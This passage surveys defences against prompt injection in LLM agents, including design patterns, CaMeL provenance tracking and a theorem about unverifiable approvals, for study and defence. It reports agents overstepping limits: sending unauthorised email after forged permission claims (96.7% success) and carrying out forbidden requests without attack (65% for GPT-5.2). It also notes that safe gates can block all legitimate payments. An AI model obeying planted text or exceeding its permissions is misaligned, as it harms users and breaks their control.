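If the attacker can write anything, a proof can still limit which actions the text is able to cause. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

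| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into the calls |
| Map and reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
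| Two models | One model has tools; another reads untrusted text and stores its answers in variables that the first can't open | Change the stored values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Minimal context | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

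For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. In the second design, the plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. Planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third step or a new recipient, but it can change what the email says.

As with controllers, the proof shows that an invariant holds, in this case that every action so far was on the approved plan. The software checks each new call against the plan before carrying it out, so the invariant holds whatever the model outputs, and the proof doesn't require analysing the neural network. It does assume that every action passes through the check and that the checking software has no bugs.

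The fifth design is the basis of CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin against a policy before each tool call. A policy could, for instance, allow the agent to send a contract only to addresses that the user typed. This prevents attacks that an ordinary sandbox can't. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox allows email at all, planted text can still cause the agent to send out private data in a plausible message.

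Python makes a complete proof difficult, however. *Operationalizing CaMeL* names three obstacles: variables can change type while a program runs, errors can change which code runs next, and a program can inspect and alter itself. Suppose a program stops with an error whenever a private number is above 100. Anyone who can see whether the next step ran learns something about the number, even though the program never sent it anywhere. The paper proposes a language whose compiler could rule out such leaks before the program starts.

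None of these designs proves that the agent completes its task. An agent that never calls a tool satisfies all the safety properties. In the payment experiments of Pandey and colleagues, the payee's name always came from an untrusted document, so a gate modelled on CaMeL prevented wrong payments by blocking all payments. They reproduced only the gate's logic, however, and chose a task that suits their own method. A proof of success would need a formal definition of success, which is simple for "stay within 1 metre of the centre" and hard for "find me a good hotel". It would also need a bound on how well the model plans and reads, and so far the only evidence of that comes from sampling.

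### Claims that an agent can't check

Some researchers doubt that a useful agent can ever be secure. The main example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) is an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real.

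The formal argument compares a real approval with one that an attacker made up, where everything the agent can observe or verify is the same in both cases. The agent must then act with the same probability q in both. It carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. If 95% of such emails are genuine, an agent that always acts carries out every attack, and one that never acts blocks the 95% that are genuine.

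Experiments suggest that current models are often in this position. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an attacker model write emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. With up to 15 attempts in each of three independent runs, the attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Most of the successful emails contained a false claim that the user had already given permission. Two filters that look for planted instructions could barely distinguish emails containing such claims from neutral ones.

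Agents also take forbidden actions without being attacked. When an email thread contained both a permitted request and a forbidden one, GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden one in 65% of cases. When the user had explicitly stated the limit, GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of cases, and two other models did so in none.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that whether two indistinguishable situations exist depends on what the agent can verify, and that the theorem doesn't prove they always do. They expect such situations to become more common as agents gain autonomy. They object to strict isolation because it would also make the agent ignore a genuine approval.

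Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2025. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can be both useful and secure. The theorem allows such agents. A restricted agent sets q to zero for every consequential action that rests on an unverified claim, which means it blocks some genuine requests. Better verification reduces how many it blocks. The refund agent could look up the approval in the company's expense system, which the sender of the email can't edit, or require independent sources to agree. If the email is the only evidence, the agent has to ask a person, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers also approve unsafe actions.
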